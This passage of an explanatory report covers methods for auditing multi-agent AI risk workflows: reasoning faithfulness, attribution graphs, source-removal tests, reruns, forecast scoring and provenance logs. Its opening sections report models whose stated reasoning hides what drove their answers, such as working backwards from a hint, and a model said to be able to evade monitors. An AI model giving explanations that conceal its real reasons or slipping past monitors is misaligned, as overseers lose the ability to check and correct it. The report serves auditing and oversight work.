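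These scores depend on which model reads the reasoning. An older Claude model found far fewer acknowledgements than a newer one in the same reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In one case, R1 was asked how doctors should respond to a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who was refusing insulin. Its reasoning repeatedly concluded that they should respect her refusal, but it also kept returning to code in the prompt that indicated the correct answer was to seek a legal guardian. R1 then chose to seek a guardian. The newer Claude model classed the reasoning as faithful because it mentioned the code and appeared to depend on it. The older one disagreed because the reasoning had argued against using the code.

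R1's explanation to the user never mentioned the code. It recommended a guardian because the woman had no family and the hospital might be liable. A reviewer who saw only that explanation would have found a plausible ethical argument and no sign of what had changed the answer.

The outlook has worsened since then. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers disclose about their models' written reasoning. "Monitorability" means how well someone who reads that reasoning can detect what a model is doing. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in it for GPT-6 Astra, and said the model can complete a much wider range of tasks than before without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still described the reasoning as legible and informative.

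OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests in which the model was told to try. It has found no sign that the model hides encoded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. Catching misconduct, the purpose of these tests, is different from explaining a supplier's rating, but both depend on the text containing the model's reasons. An organisation that upgrades its workflow to a stronger model may get better conclusions but less informative reasoning.

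### What users are shown

Many users never see the model's written reasoning. Redwood Research could get only summaries from Claude Fable 5 and from every GPT and Gemini model it tested. A summary can omit a passing reference to a hint that was in the original, and the user cannot compare the two. A workflow that logs "the model's reasoning" may therefore have logged only a summary, and it should record which one it logged.

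Developers have reason to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman accept these reasons, and propose that developers give the full text to a limited group of governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. METR has already received raw reasoning from developers for a pilot risk assessment. But the group would not include the reviewer at a valve manufacturer or a police force.

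Even the full text of a model's reasoning may be hard to read, because some models drift from standard English and use words in ways people find unnatural. When OpenAI published reasoning from misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language "translations" beside the original, and an auditor who relied on these would have to trust the translation too.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the computation directly. An attribution graph, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025, is a map of the internal steps that led a model from a particular prompt to a particular piece of its answer. Researchers build one in five steps:

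1. They train a second network to imitate part of the model's computation. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than the model's own, because each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a number close to 60.
2. They give the model one prompt and record which features are active.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next piece of the answer. The features become points on a graph and the contributions become links.
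4. They remove the weak links, then group and label the features that remain.
5. They return to the original model, suppress some of the features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The fifth step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which may not match the model.

Barez and colleagues recount two results from this work. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a remembered pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In the other, a trigonometry question came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the result would be 4.

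In both cases, researchers learned something about how the model reached its answer, so it is sometimes possible to know at least part of a model's reasons. The model's own explanation was wrong both times.

But these examples are poor evidence of how often the method works, because both questions were very short and researchers are more likely to publish graphs they can make sense of. Barez and colleagues list several general problems with internal inspection. The most detailed methods need a lot of computing power and don't scale to the largest models, while methods that need less give only a rough picture. Experts can find the results hard to interpret. Suppressing one part of a model can disturb others. Another part may also take over its function, which makes the suppressed part look unimportant when it wasn't.

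A risk report would be harder to inspect this way, because each graph explains one small piece of text and a report contains thousands. A graph of the word "likely" would also trace back only to the input of the model that wrote it. If other agents had read the forty documents and passed on notes, the graph would end at the notes. The reviewer would need more graphs to find out why an agent had left the refinancing agreement out of its notes.

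Later research tries to reduce the work of inspection or make its results easier to read. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in words what happens in each layer of a model for every piece of reasoning text it produces, then trains a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The paper reports that the method also works on other datasets and types of model. With a tool like this, a reviewer could identify which passages to distrust without anyone having to draw a graph.

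Another approach is to build models that are easier to inspect from the start. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves smaller circuits that researchers can identify more easily. These networks perform worse than ordinary models of the same size, and matching an ordinary model would require a much larger network, which is currently impractical.

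None of these experiments involved a long report based on many documents. Using their methods to audit such a report would be a research project, and it might not produce a usable answer.

### Who could carry out an inspection

Inspecting a model's internals requires its weights and the intermediate values it computes. Companies that sell access to closed models don't give these to ordinary customers. Even specialist evaluators may get only part of what they need. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has said it would generally try to share information about a model's architecture with evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned of a high risk of leaks.

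With an open-weight model, the organisation can save the full reasoning, keep an exact copy of the model and let an outside researcher examine both. The open models in Redwood's test were also more likely than the closed ones to acknowledge the hints they followed. For an organisation that expects challenges to its conclusions, these advantages may justify using a somewhat less capable model. It would still need someone with the skills to do the inspection.

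Barez and colleagues argue for holding models to a higher standard than human analysts, who also give reasons that may not be their real ones. They say that people in critical jobs face cross-examination against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to conceal its aims, and that researchers are allowed to look inside a model in ways that nobody may look inside a person. The first difference exists only if nobody checks the model's sources, and a careful reviewer would check them. The point about looking inside is right in principle, but it doesn't help a manufacturer that rents a closed model. Its reviewer can't inspect the model's computation any more than an analyst's brain, and has to learn what they can by changing the inputs and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

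## Testing the workflow without seeing its reasoning

A manufacturer that rents a closed model can still rerun the workflow with different inputs. If removing the article about the auditor's resignation lowers the supplier's estimated chance of failure from 70 to 40 per cent, the article probably influenced the estimate, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it.

### Removing a source

The source removal test reruns the workflow without one source. If *f*(*S*) is the probability of failure that the workflow gives for the set of sources *S*, then

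Influence of source *i* = *f*(*S*) − *f*(*S* without *i*)

After removing a document, the reviewer has to repeat every step that used it, because another agent's notes may otherwise still contain its information. The reviewer also needs to use the documents saved from the original run, because a new web search may find a second copy of the article and put the evidence back.

Duplicate evidence is the main pitfall when a reviewer removes reports one at a time. Suppose two newspapers reported that the supplier missed a loan payment, and the workflow puts the chance of failure at 0.7. Removing either report changes nothing, because the other contains the same information. Each report therefore has an influence of zero, and a reviewer could easily conclude that the missed payment played no part, even though removing both reports lowers the probability to 0.2.

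Some sources reveal a risk only when read together. For example, a loan agreement may let the bank demand repayment if the supplier's cash falls below $2 million, while the supplier's accounts show only $1.5 million.

| Documents kept | Two reports of one missed payment | Loan agreement and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Only the second | 0.7 | 0.2 |
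| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing the loan agreement, the accounts, or both lowers the probability by 0.5. Adding the two individual effects gives 1.0, twice the effect of removing both.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves the adding-up problem. To calculate it, we add the sources one at a time in every possible order and average how much each one changes the result. Whichever newspaper report comes first raises the probability by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.25. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses the method to calculate how much an AI search engine should pay each publisher, and splitting the credit between duplicates makes sense for that purpose.

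It's less helpful for an audit. The loan agreement and the accounts also get 0.25 each, even though the conclusion still holds if one newspaper retracts its report but no longer holds if the accounts turn out to be wrong. A reviewer should therefore look at the four results in the table as well as the averages.

Exact Shapley values also need a result for every subset of the sources. Twelve sources have 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, and forty have more than a trillion. Removing sources in groups takes far fewer runs. A reviewer who has already traced the reports to their origins can remove everything from one news agency together, so forty documents with fifteen origins need fifteen removals. This handles duplicates well, but the reviewer still has to read the documents to spot pairs like the loan agreement and the accounts.

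### Estimating influence from fewer runs

*ContextCite* (2024), an influential early method, avoids running the model on every subset of sources. It removes random selections of sources and measures how likely the model is to give its original answer each time. It then fits a simple formula that gives each source a weight, which serves as its influence score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this can work with fewer removals than there are sources because an answer often depends on only a few of them.

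The shortcut can give zero weight to a source that mattered. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied the method to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, treating each sentence as a source, and used 64 removals. That is too few to determine 77 weights, so the method sets most of them to zero. A sentence may get a zero only because the method assigned its weight to a similar sentence.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four such methods on three open models. On three standard datasets, ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, for predicting the effect of removing different combinations of text. But these scores concern the probability of the same wording, and a reviewer cares about the conclusion. On a set of cybersecurity questions, taking out the passage that ContextCite ranked highest removed 38 per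 cent of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B had gained from the documents. For the larger Qwen3 32B the loss was only 7 per cent, so the top-ranked passage was rarely essential.

Other methods make different compromises:

- **Sampled Shapley values.** *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of ten model calls per document, or 120 for twelve sources. The calculation assumes that documents are independent, which the paper admits is unrealistic for documents collected to answer one question.
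- **A smaller stand-in model.** *AttriBoT* (2024) saves money by running the removals on a smaller model. The smaller the stand-in, the less its scores match those of the model under test.
- **No reruns at all.** Patel and colleagues have a language model judge how well each source supports each point in the answer, then calculate Shapley values from those judgements. On one dataset this used 5.4 per cent of the text processing that exact Shapley values needed, and its choice of relevant sources overlapped closely with people's (0.88 out of 1). But a source that supports the answer gets credit even if the model ignored it, so the method can't replace a removal test.
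- **Calculus on the model's internals.** Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing every source with a number of calls that doesn't grow with the number of sources. Their proof assumes that the model responds smoothly as a source fades out. They tested it on a model with one billion parameters and twelve short passages, where they say that simply removing each passage might be faster. It estimates single removals, so duplicates would still score zero.

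Most of these methods also need the probability of each word, which companies that sell access to closed models don't always provide. They were built for a model that reads a fixed set of documents and answers once. In a workflow with several agents, one run may involve dozens of model calls, so group removal is probably the most practical choice.

### Sources the model already knew

Removing a source may also have no effect because the model learned the same information in training. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training their models on some of the documents and measuring influence before and after. For three of the four methods, including ContextCite, the scores shifted downwards after training. The documents still supported the answers, but the models could now produce those answers without them.

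The researchers then tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model already knew. At best, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A score near zero therefore doesn't show whether a source was irrelevant, another source repeated it, or the model remembered its contents.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's internal state with and without the document to look for signs that the model relied on memory. This requires an open model. Auditors without one can test for this by changing the document so that it no longer matches what the model memorized.

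### Changing a source

To test whether the auditor's resignation mattered, a reviewer can edit the article to say that the supplier reappointed its auditor in March. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which uses such edits to find facts missing from summaries, requires each edit to change the fact, not just the wording, keep the same type of information in the same form, and remain grammatical and plausible. The reviewer also has to edit every other document that mentions the resignation. If four others still report it, the test measures how the workflow handles conflicting reports.

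A second edit should change the wording but keep the meaning. If that moves the estimate as much as the reappointment did, the workflow is responding to wording. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) trained a model that passed 92 per cent of its paraphrase tests. The model did worse on edits that changed how many things a statement covered. From the statement that not all six sensors had passed a test, it inferred that some had, although the statement would also be true if none had. A risk workflow could make the same mistake with "not all creditors have been paid".

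Edits can also reveal influences that no list of sources would include. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent investigate odd behaviour in other models by editing their prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Each investigation tried 5 to 15 edits and cost about $1 to $2, but covered a single prompt, not a whole workflow.

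Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made from reading the conversation alone. A reviewer who can rerun the workflow therefore has good reason to try edits before inspecting the model's internal activity.

Two other easy tests are to shuffle the documents and to swap a name. The order of the documents shouldn't affect the conclusion, but Patel and colleagues found in a test on 30 questions that the older model Claude Haiku 3.5 picked out the relevant sources more accurately when they came first than when the order was random. Putting a national newspaper's name on an anonymous forum post shows how much weight the workflow gives to reputation. Some change in the estimate is reasonable, because a newspaper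 usually checks its stories. Changing the supplier's country throughout the file is a stricter test. If the evidence stays the same and nothing in it depends on the country, a large change in the estimate needs an explanation.

### Why the same request gives different reports

All these tests compare one run with another, so the reviewer has to know how much the result varies when a run is repeated without changes. A small random difference in the model's early wording can send an agent to different pages, and search engines add more variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) found that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query sent twice within a short time, and that the differences were larger a week later.

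In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity request ten times. They compared each pair of reports by dividing the number of items found in both by the number found in at least one. The median was 0.12 for the names of organisations, products and other entities. For web addresses it was just over 0.01, so two reports that each cited about 79 pages typically had one or two in common. Well-known governments and hacking groups recurred much more often than individual products and techniques.

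Two reports can cite different pages for the same fact, and Pykälä and Kaski didn't measure whether the ten reports reached the same conclusions. They also used only one request and one system. Still, anyone auditing such a report by running the request again should expect a new set of sources to check.

Repeated runs give more consistent results when the documents are kept fixed. *TaxoBench* (2026) had models organise research papers and ran each model three times. When the papers were supplied, scores on one of its main measures had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of at most 0.43 percentage points. Scores varied more when the agents searched for the papers themselves. A reviewer should therefore test the interpretation on saved documents and test the search separately.

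Difficult tasks can also make agents inconsistent, so one successful run does not show that an agent is reliable. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, agents that solved a problem on the first attempt solved it again in 49 of 70 further attempts with different random noise. Agents that failed the first time solved it in 16 of 250 further attempts.

### How many reruns are enough

The number of reruns depends on how much the estimate varies and how small a change the reviewer wants to detect. A common approximation is

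Runs needed with the source, and again without it ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation between unchanged runs, and *d* is the change in the average. This gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the valve supplier's estimated chance of failure has a standard deviation of 0.1, the numbers are:

| Change to detect | Runs with the source | Runs without it |
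|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 64 |

The formula is only approximate when there are very few runs, and the reviewer first needs perhaps ten unchanged runs to estimate *s*. After that, a drop of 0.5 will be obvious almost immediately.

Testing each of the forty documents for a change of 0.1 would take 656 runs, including the 16 with every document in place. Even if none were influential, about two would seem so by chance. A better approach is to remove groups of documents first, then test individual documents only in the groups whose removal changes the result.

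Researchers face the same costs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran most of its agents 64 times per question, but OpenAI's o4-mini deep research only 8 times because of the expense. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per edit when building their evaluation. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. They excluded the cases in between, which a reviewer can't always do.

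Repeating runs also makes Shapley values more stable, according to *llmSHAP* (2025), but the values may then no longer add up exactly to the total effect. If another model scores each written report, its judgements add more noise. Patel and colleagues found that an AI judge gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would consider equivalent. It's better to have the workflow state a probability itself.

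If the unchanged reruns produce estimates from 0.3 to 0.8, the report should give that range and not just 0.7.

### Scoring conclusions against what happened

An organisation can also keep its workflow's estimates and compare them with later events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the workflow assessed three suppliers:

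| Estimated chance of failure | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Failed | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 0.7 | Survived | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 0.2 | Survived | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.54 ÷ 3, or 0.18. Zero is perfect, and saying 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

A low score can be almost meaningless for rare risks. If 5 per cent of suppliers fail each year, a workflow that assigns every supplier a failure probability of 0.05 will get an excellent-looking score of about 0.05 without identifying any supplier in trouble. The workflow's score should always appear next to the score from predicting the average failure rate for every supplier.

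The workflow in this example is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 5 per cent chance happen about 5 per cent of the time. Calibration is hard to check when events are rare. Among 100 suppliers that each really have a 5 per cent chance of failing, between one and nine will usually fail. A year of results therefore isn't enough to distinguish a good workflow from one whose estimates are nearly twice as high as they should be. For terrorist attacks or new epidemics, an organisation could wait decades for enough outcomes.

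Early payments that keep a weak supplier in business spoil the score too, because a correct warning then counts as a mistake.

### Back-tests and hindsight

A back-test is faster than waiting for outcomes because it runs the workflow on old documents. But a language model may have learned what happened next from its training data. It could "predict" a famous 2023 bankruptcy without finding any warning in the 2022 accounts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research in which telling models to pretend they didn't know the outcome did not solve this problem.

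CFA Institute's *AI's Role in Addressing Risk in Supply Chains at Scale* (2026) describes a back-test that dealt with the problem by leaving out part of the system. The system flags company filings whose language has become vaguer or more complicated, and a large language model then reads them. Its developers tested it on Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for Boeing. It flagged Spirit based on filings available in early 2023, eleven months before a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024.

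The developers excluded the large language model because its training data would have included the accident. That was the right decision, but the test therefore didn't cover the part of the system that interprets the filings for an analyst. They also report only one supplier, whose problems they knew about when they chose it, and don't say how many healthy companies the system would have flagged. Spirit's language steadily got worse but was never extreme compared with its peers', so the number of false alarms matters a lot.

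Li and colleagues avoided the training problem by choosing an event too recent for the models to know about. They picked eleven moments in the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026 and asked 42 questions with checkable answers, supplying only news published before each moment. The models did better on economic and logistical questions than on political ones involving many parties. On 27 February, the day before American and Israeli strikes, GPT-5.4 gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks between the United States and Iran.

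Some hindsight probably remained. Li and colleagues chose the moments partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, and people tend to remember events that turned out to matter. News sites also update their articles, so a page dated 28 February can contain later information unless someone saved it that day.

They also allowed at least a week for events to happen and counted any that hadn't happened by the time of writing as a "no", while warning that some of those answers could change. A risk workflow should set the deadline before it makes the estimate. If it estimates that a supplier will probably fail within a year, nobody should mark that estimate wrong after three months.

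### Live forecasting contests

Contests on future events avoid both problems, since nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points.

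The best AI systems can forecast very well. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a company can't assume its own workflow performs as well as the top ten.

Test results also depend on the type of question. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people with outstanding forecasting records. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the top systems may partly be copying prices from prediction markets, and that many questions are about things like sports results. There is no prediction market for a small valve company, so a workflow that relied on market prices could do well in a contest and still be little use to the manufacturer.

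### Whether a good record can replace an audit

People often trust a forecaster because of its record, without asking for reasons, as when they take an umbrella without checking the weather model. If a workflow has made thousands of similar estimates and they were mostly well calibrated, that record is strong evidence of how far to trust the next one, perhaps stronger than a persuasive explanation. A manufacturer could reasonably use such a workflow to decide which fifty suppliers its staff should examine first.

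But a record describes an average, so it can look fine even when some conclusions are bad. Suppose a workflow gives 100 suppliers a 70 per cent chance of failing. This is right for 95 of them, but for the other five it has used lawsuits against companies with similar names, and their real chance is 5 per cent. The expected number of failures is then about 67 instead of 70. Random variation typically moves the total by four or five, so the record would still look fine. Anyone who opened the court documents for one of those five suppliers could find the mistake. A supplier that lost a contract because of another company's lawsuits would be right to demand that check.

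A record of past ratings and outcomes can also reveal a fault that auditing a single report might miss. If the workflow gave a group of suppliers a 70 per cent chance of failing and only 40 per cent of them failed, its next rating of 70 per cent is probably too high, even if every citation is correct. The reviewer should lower it or find out why this supplier is different.

The record has to come from the same workflow and similar questions, and a change of model version may make old results a poor guide. Unusual decisions may have no useful record. West Midlands Police could not have scored its advice on the Maccabi fans against the outcome, because the fans stayed away and nobody knows what would have happened if they had come.

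## What a record of model roles shows and leaves out

An organisation can tell whether a workflow's past results still apply only if it has a record of which model did what. Some organisations publish a short role table, which might show that one model searched, another extracted the claims and a third criticised the draft. The table is useful, but a reviewer who has nothing else can check very little.

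### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is a log of what went into each intermediate result and who or what produced it. For each step in the valve workflow, it would contain:

- the inputs, such as a saved filing or the notes that another agent passed on
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions that the user never sees
- the model's name and exact version, and the service that ran it
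- the settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in picking words
- the output, as it was before anyone edited it
- human decisions, such as deleting a claim, with a name, a date and a reason.

The record also has to show how these items are connected. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard for this called PROV, and Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out its data model. As the documentation of the software library prov explains, the model links three types of item. Entities are things such as documents and claims. Activities happen over a period of time and use or produce entities. Agents bear some responsibility for what happened, and may be people, organisations or software. (This is a broader meaning of "agent" than a model with a task and tools.)

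One claim in the valve report might have these links:

| Item | Link | Linked item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the auditor resigned | was generated by | Extraction run on 14 April |
| Extraction run on 14 April | used | Saved copy of the filing |
| Extraction run on 14 April | was associated with | The model, with its version |
| Claim that the auditor resigned | was derived from | Saved copy of the filing |

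A reviewer can follow such links back from the word "likely" to every document behind it. If a newspaper retracts an article, the reviewer can also follow the links forward to every claim and agent's note that used it. Those claims and notes are the steps to repeat in a source removal test.

A "used" link shows only that the software gave the filing to the model, not that the filing influenced the output. A provenance record can therefore be accurate even when the model cites a filing that didn't influence its output.

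### A role table without the log

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) includes an unusually careful table of model roles but almost none of the log behind it. The workflow searched 56,198 pages from 84 websites of German public health insurers for passages that a specialist should check, such as outdated medical advice, and produced 35,998 records for review.

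The role table includes these five jobs:

| Job | Model named in the table | How much weight the output carries |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting pages by priority | None | Shows only a page's place in the process |
| In-depth review | None | Candidate evidence, before any checks |
| Comparing two models' verdicts | None | A sign of reliability only |
| Second look at 300 low-priority pages | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | One model's stress test, with no human standard |
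| Looking for insurers' public editorial policies | A label, "codex_live_first_pass" | Exploratory, with no independent human check |

The last column is the best part of the table, and other organisations should copy it. It is a warning not to treat a model's flag as a finding. Möller also requires a person to check the quotation, its context, any official source and the counterarguments before anyone makes a public claim about a particular page or insurer.

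Möller releases no prompts, model outputs or workflow logs, and keeps the code and thresholds private. (Möller is developing a commercial audit service for these websites.) Anyone can use the public files to recompute the totals, but not to check whether a particular page deserved its flag. Möller names the two models in the comparison, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not the models used for the sorting and in-depth review that produced the 35,998 records.

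The public files also include a separate list of model uses, which omits two of the jobs in the paper's table. Möller notes the omission and says the table is correct. Even a careful author can miss entries when compiling such a list by hand, and an organisation may be badly wrong about its own tools, as West Midlands Police was when its chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI.

The model names matter because different models can give very different results, which a table listing only "AI reviewer" would not show. Gemini found something to review on 100 of the 300 low-priority pages. Möller then had two other models judge one set of 100 pages from that sample. Kimi K2.6 put 31 of them in the most serious category, and DeepSeek v4 Pro put 7 there.

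With a full log, a reviewer could answer many more questions:

| Question | Role table | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Did one model both draft and check the report? | Yes, if it names the models | Yes |
| Did the critic have the sources, or only the draft? | No | Yes |
| What did the critic object to, and did the drafter fix it? | No | Yes |
| Which documents did the workflow discard? | No | Yes |
| Who overruled the model, and why? | No | Yes, if they recorded a reason |
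| Did a particular document change the conclusion? | No | No, but the reviewer has what they need for a rerun |

### What two checklists ask for

Medical researchers face a similar problem with systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question. Like a risk workflow, a systematic review involves searching, discarding most of the results, extracting facts and combining them. Most authors follow a reporting guideline called PRISMA, which contains little about AI. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to fill that gap.

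Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, analysed 888 papers on automating such reviews. Of the papers since 2023 that used ready-made software, 38 per cent reported no evaluation of it, compared with 9 per cent of those that used language models. This lack of reported evaluation is a concern because ready-made tools are the easiest to adopt.

Their checklist has 16 items. Authors should report the model, its version and provider, the access date, the prompts and settings, and how they turned outputs into decisions. They should also state what share of the outputs people checked independently, how they handled disagreements, and who kept final responsibility. Another item covers important configurations that the authors tried and rejected, which would help an auditor notice if someone had adjusted a workflow until it gave the answer they wanted.

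How much technical detail authors should report depends on which of five levels the system falls into, from ready-made software to teams of agents. For teams of agents, authors should also describe each agent's role, what the agents passed to one another, how they resolved conflicts and when they stopped, and should keep logs that cover all the agents.

Zabaleta and Lin stress that these levels measure complexity, not risk. A simple tool that excludes documents without human review can do more damage than a team of agents whose drafts people check in full. In the valve workflow, the filter that discarded 260 documents probably deserves more testing than the model that wrote the final text.

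*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) also asks authors to plan the AI's role before they start. The plan should set out what the AI may do, how the team will test it, when a person must overrule it and when the team will stop using it. The team then logs each use, including the exclusions the AI proposed, the ones people reversed, and any changes to the data the AI extracted. The team also lists important failures, such as a relevant study the AI missed.

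The rule on repeating tests may be the most useful part for a risk workflow. The team tests the AI on a small set of documents whose correct answers people have already agreed on. It repeats the test whenever the model, settings, prompts or selection criteria change, the mix of documents shifts, or people start to overrule the AI more often.

Both proposals call for releasing the kind of prompts that Möller keeps private. They make an exception for legal and ethical obstacles, which a company could easily stretch to cover trade secrets. An organisation that can't publish its prompts could still show them to an auditor in confidence.

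It is too early to say whether either checklist makes a review easier to audit. Moghaddam and Alipour consulted 21 specialists while developing theirs. Zabaleta and Lin have not yet tested theirs with users, and PRISMA's governing body has not endorsed it.

### Protecting the record from later changes

A log is weaker evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Wenzel, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Workflow for Full Traceability of AI Decisions*, built a system that makes such edits detectable. It produces two documents. The first describes how the developer trained the model, including the data, settings and test results. The second describes a single decision, including the input, the output, the time and the software versions, and links to the first.

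Training and decisions both happen in a protected part of the processor, which the rest of the computer can't normally read or alter. A program there signs each document with a secret key. If anyone changes a document later, the signature no longer matches.

A user of this system can detect that someone has replaced the stored model or altered a decision before it arrived. The system does not detect false examples in the training data or misleading inputs, although the documents would help an investigator look for them afterwards.

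Wenzel and colleagues demonstrated it with an app that tells poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. In a test that used tables of mushroom features instead of photographs, training took 157 times as long with protection as without it. Setup, such as loading software, took up almost 99 per cent of the protected run, so the slowdown might be much smaller for a longer job.

They didn't test a language model. A manufacturer that rents one could not produce the training document, because only the developer has that information. It could still sign its own log of prompts, documents and replies, which would take far fewer resources. This would serve the same purpose as the rule that American financial auditors may add to a finished file but not delete from it. The signature would show that nobody had changed an entry since the software signed it, but not that the log was complete. For example, it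 would not reveal whether the software had failed to record the document about the bank's agreement to refinance the supplier.

### Finding the agent that made a mistake

When several agents produce a report, a full log makes it possible to work out where an error came from. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* does this by comparing what each agent wrote with what that agent had received. A language model acts as the judge and tests one sentence at a time:

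1. It looks through the agent's inputs for every passage that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the agent made up at least part of it.
2. It sets aside any passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It checks whether the sentence has a citation of its own. If not, the agent left it out.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations also appear in the sentence. If these aren't enough to support the sentence, the agent dropped a citation that it needed.

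If the sentence passes, the judge moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passages and repeats the test. It continues until it finds a mistake or reaches an original document.

The researchers applied this to three open-source research systems, using 20 tasks. They measured how often each agent made mistakes in a sample of its sentences, and separately traced the errors in the final reports. These are the results for the main agents:

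| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

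In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but the orchestrator accounted for most of the errors in the final report. One reason is that much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. Another is that the method starts with the agent that wrote the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's 84.7 per cent share therefore probably understates how much the earlier agents contributed.

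About 70 per cent of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation mistakes, and the rest were statements that its inputs didn't fully support. A reviewer may be able to repair a missing citation by searching the log, but has to remove an invented fact.

The type of task mattered a lot. MS-Agent's searcher, which used the small model GPT-5 nano, summarised one document at a time and made mistakes in 0.9 per cent of its sampled sentences. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a search together and made mistakes in 62 per cent. The two systems also used different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference, but a reviewer with limited time should probably start with the steps that combine documents.

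The researchers then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources in place of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points. The standard errors were three to four points, so part or all of each gain may be due to chance.

The verdicts are not reliable enough to settle an individual case. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automatic verdict matched the verdict people had agreed on 76 per cent of the time. If each verdict independently has a 76 per cent chance of being right, a trace through two agents has a 58 per cent chance of being right at both. The method is best for finding weak points in a workflow and deciding which part of the log a reviewer should read first.

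### Audit findings that point to the log

A log of dozens of model calls can be too long for anyone to read, so an organisation may ask another model to audit it. A reviewer then has to check that model's findings. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) found in *EAIR* that this checking is much easier if the auditing model has to follow a strict format.

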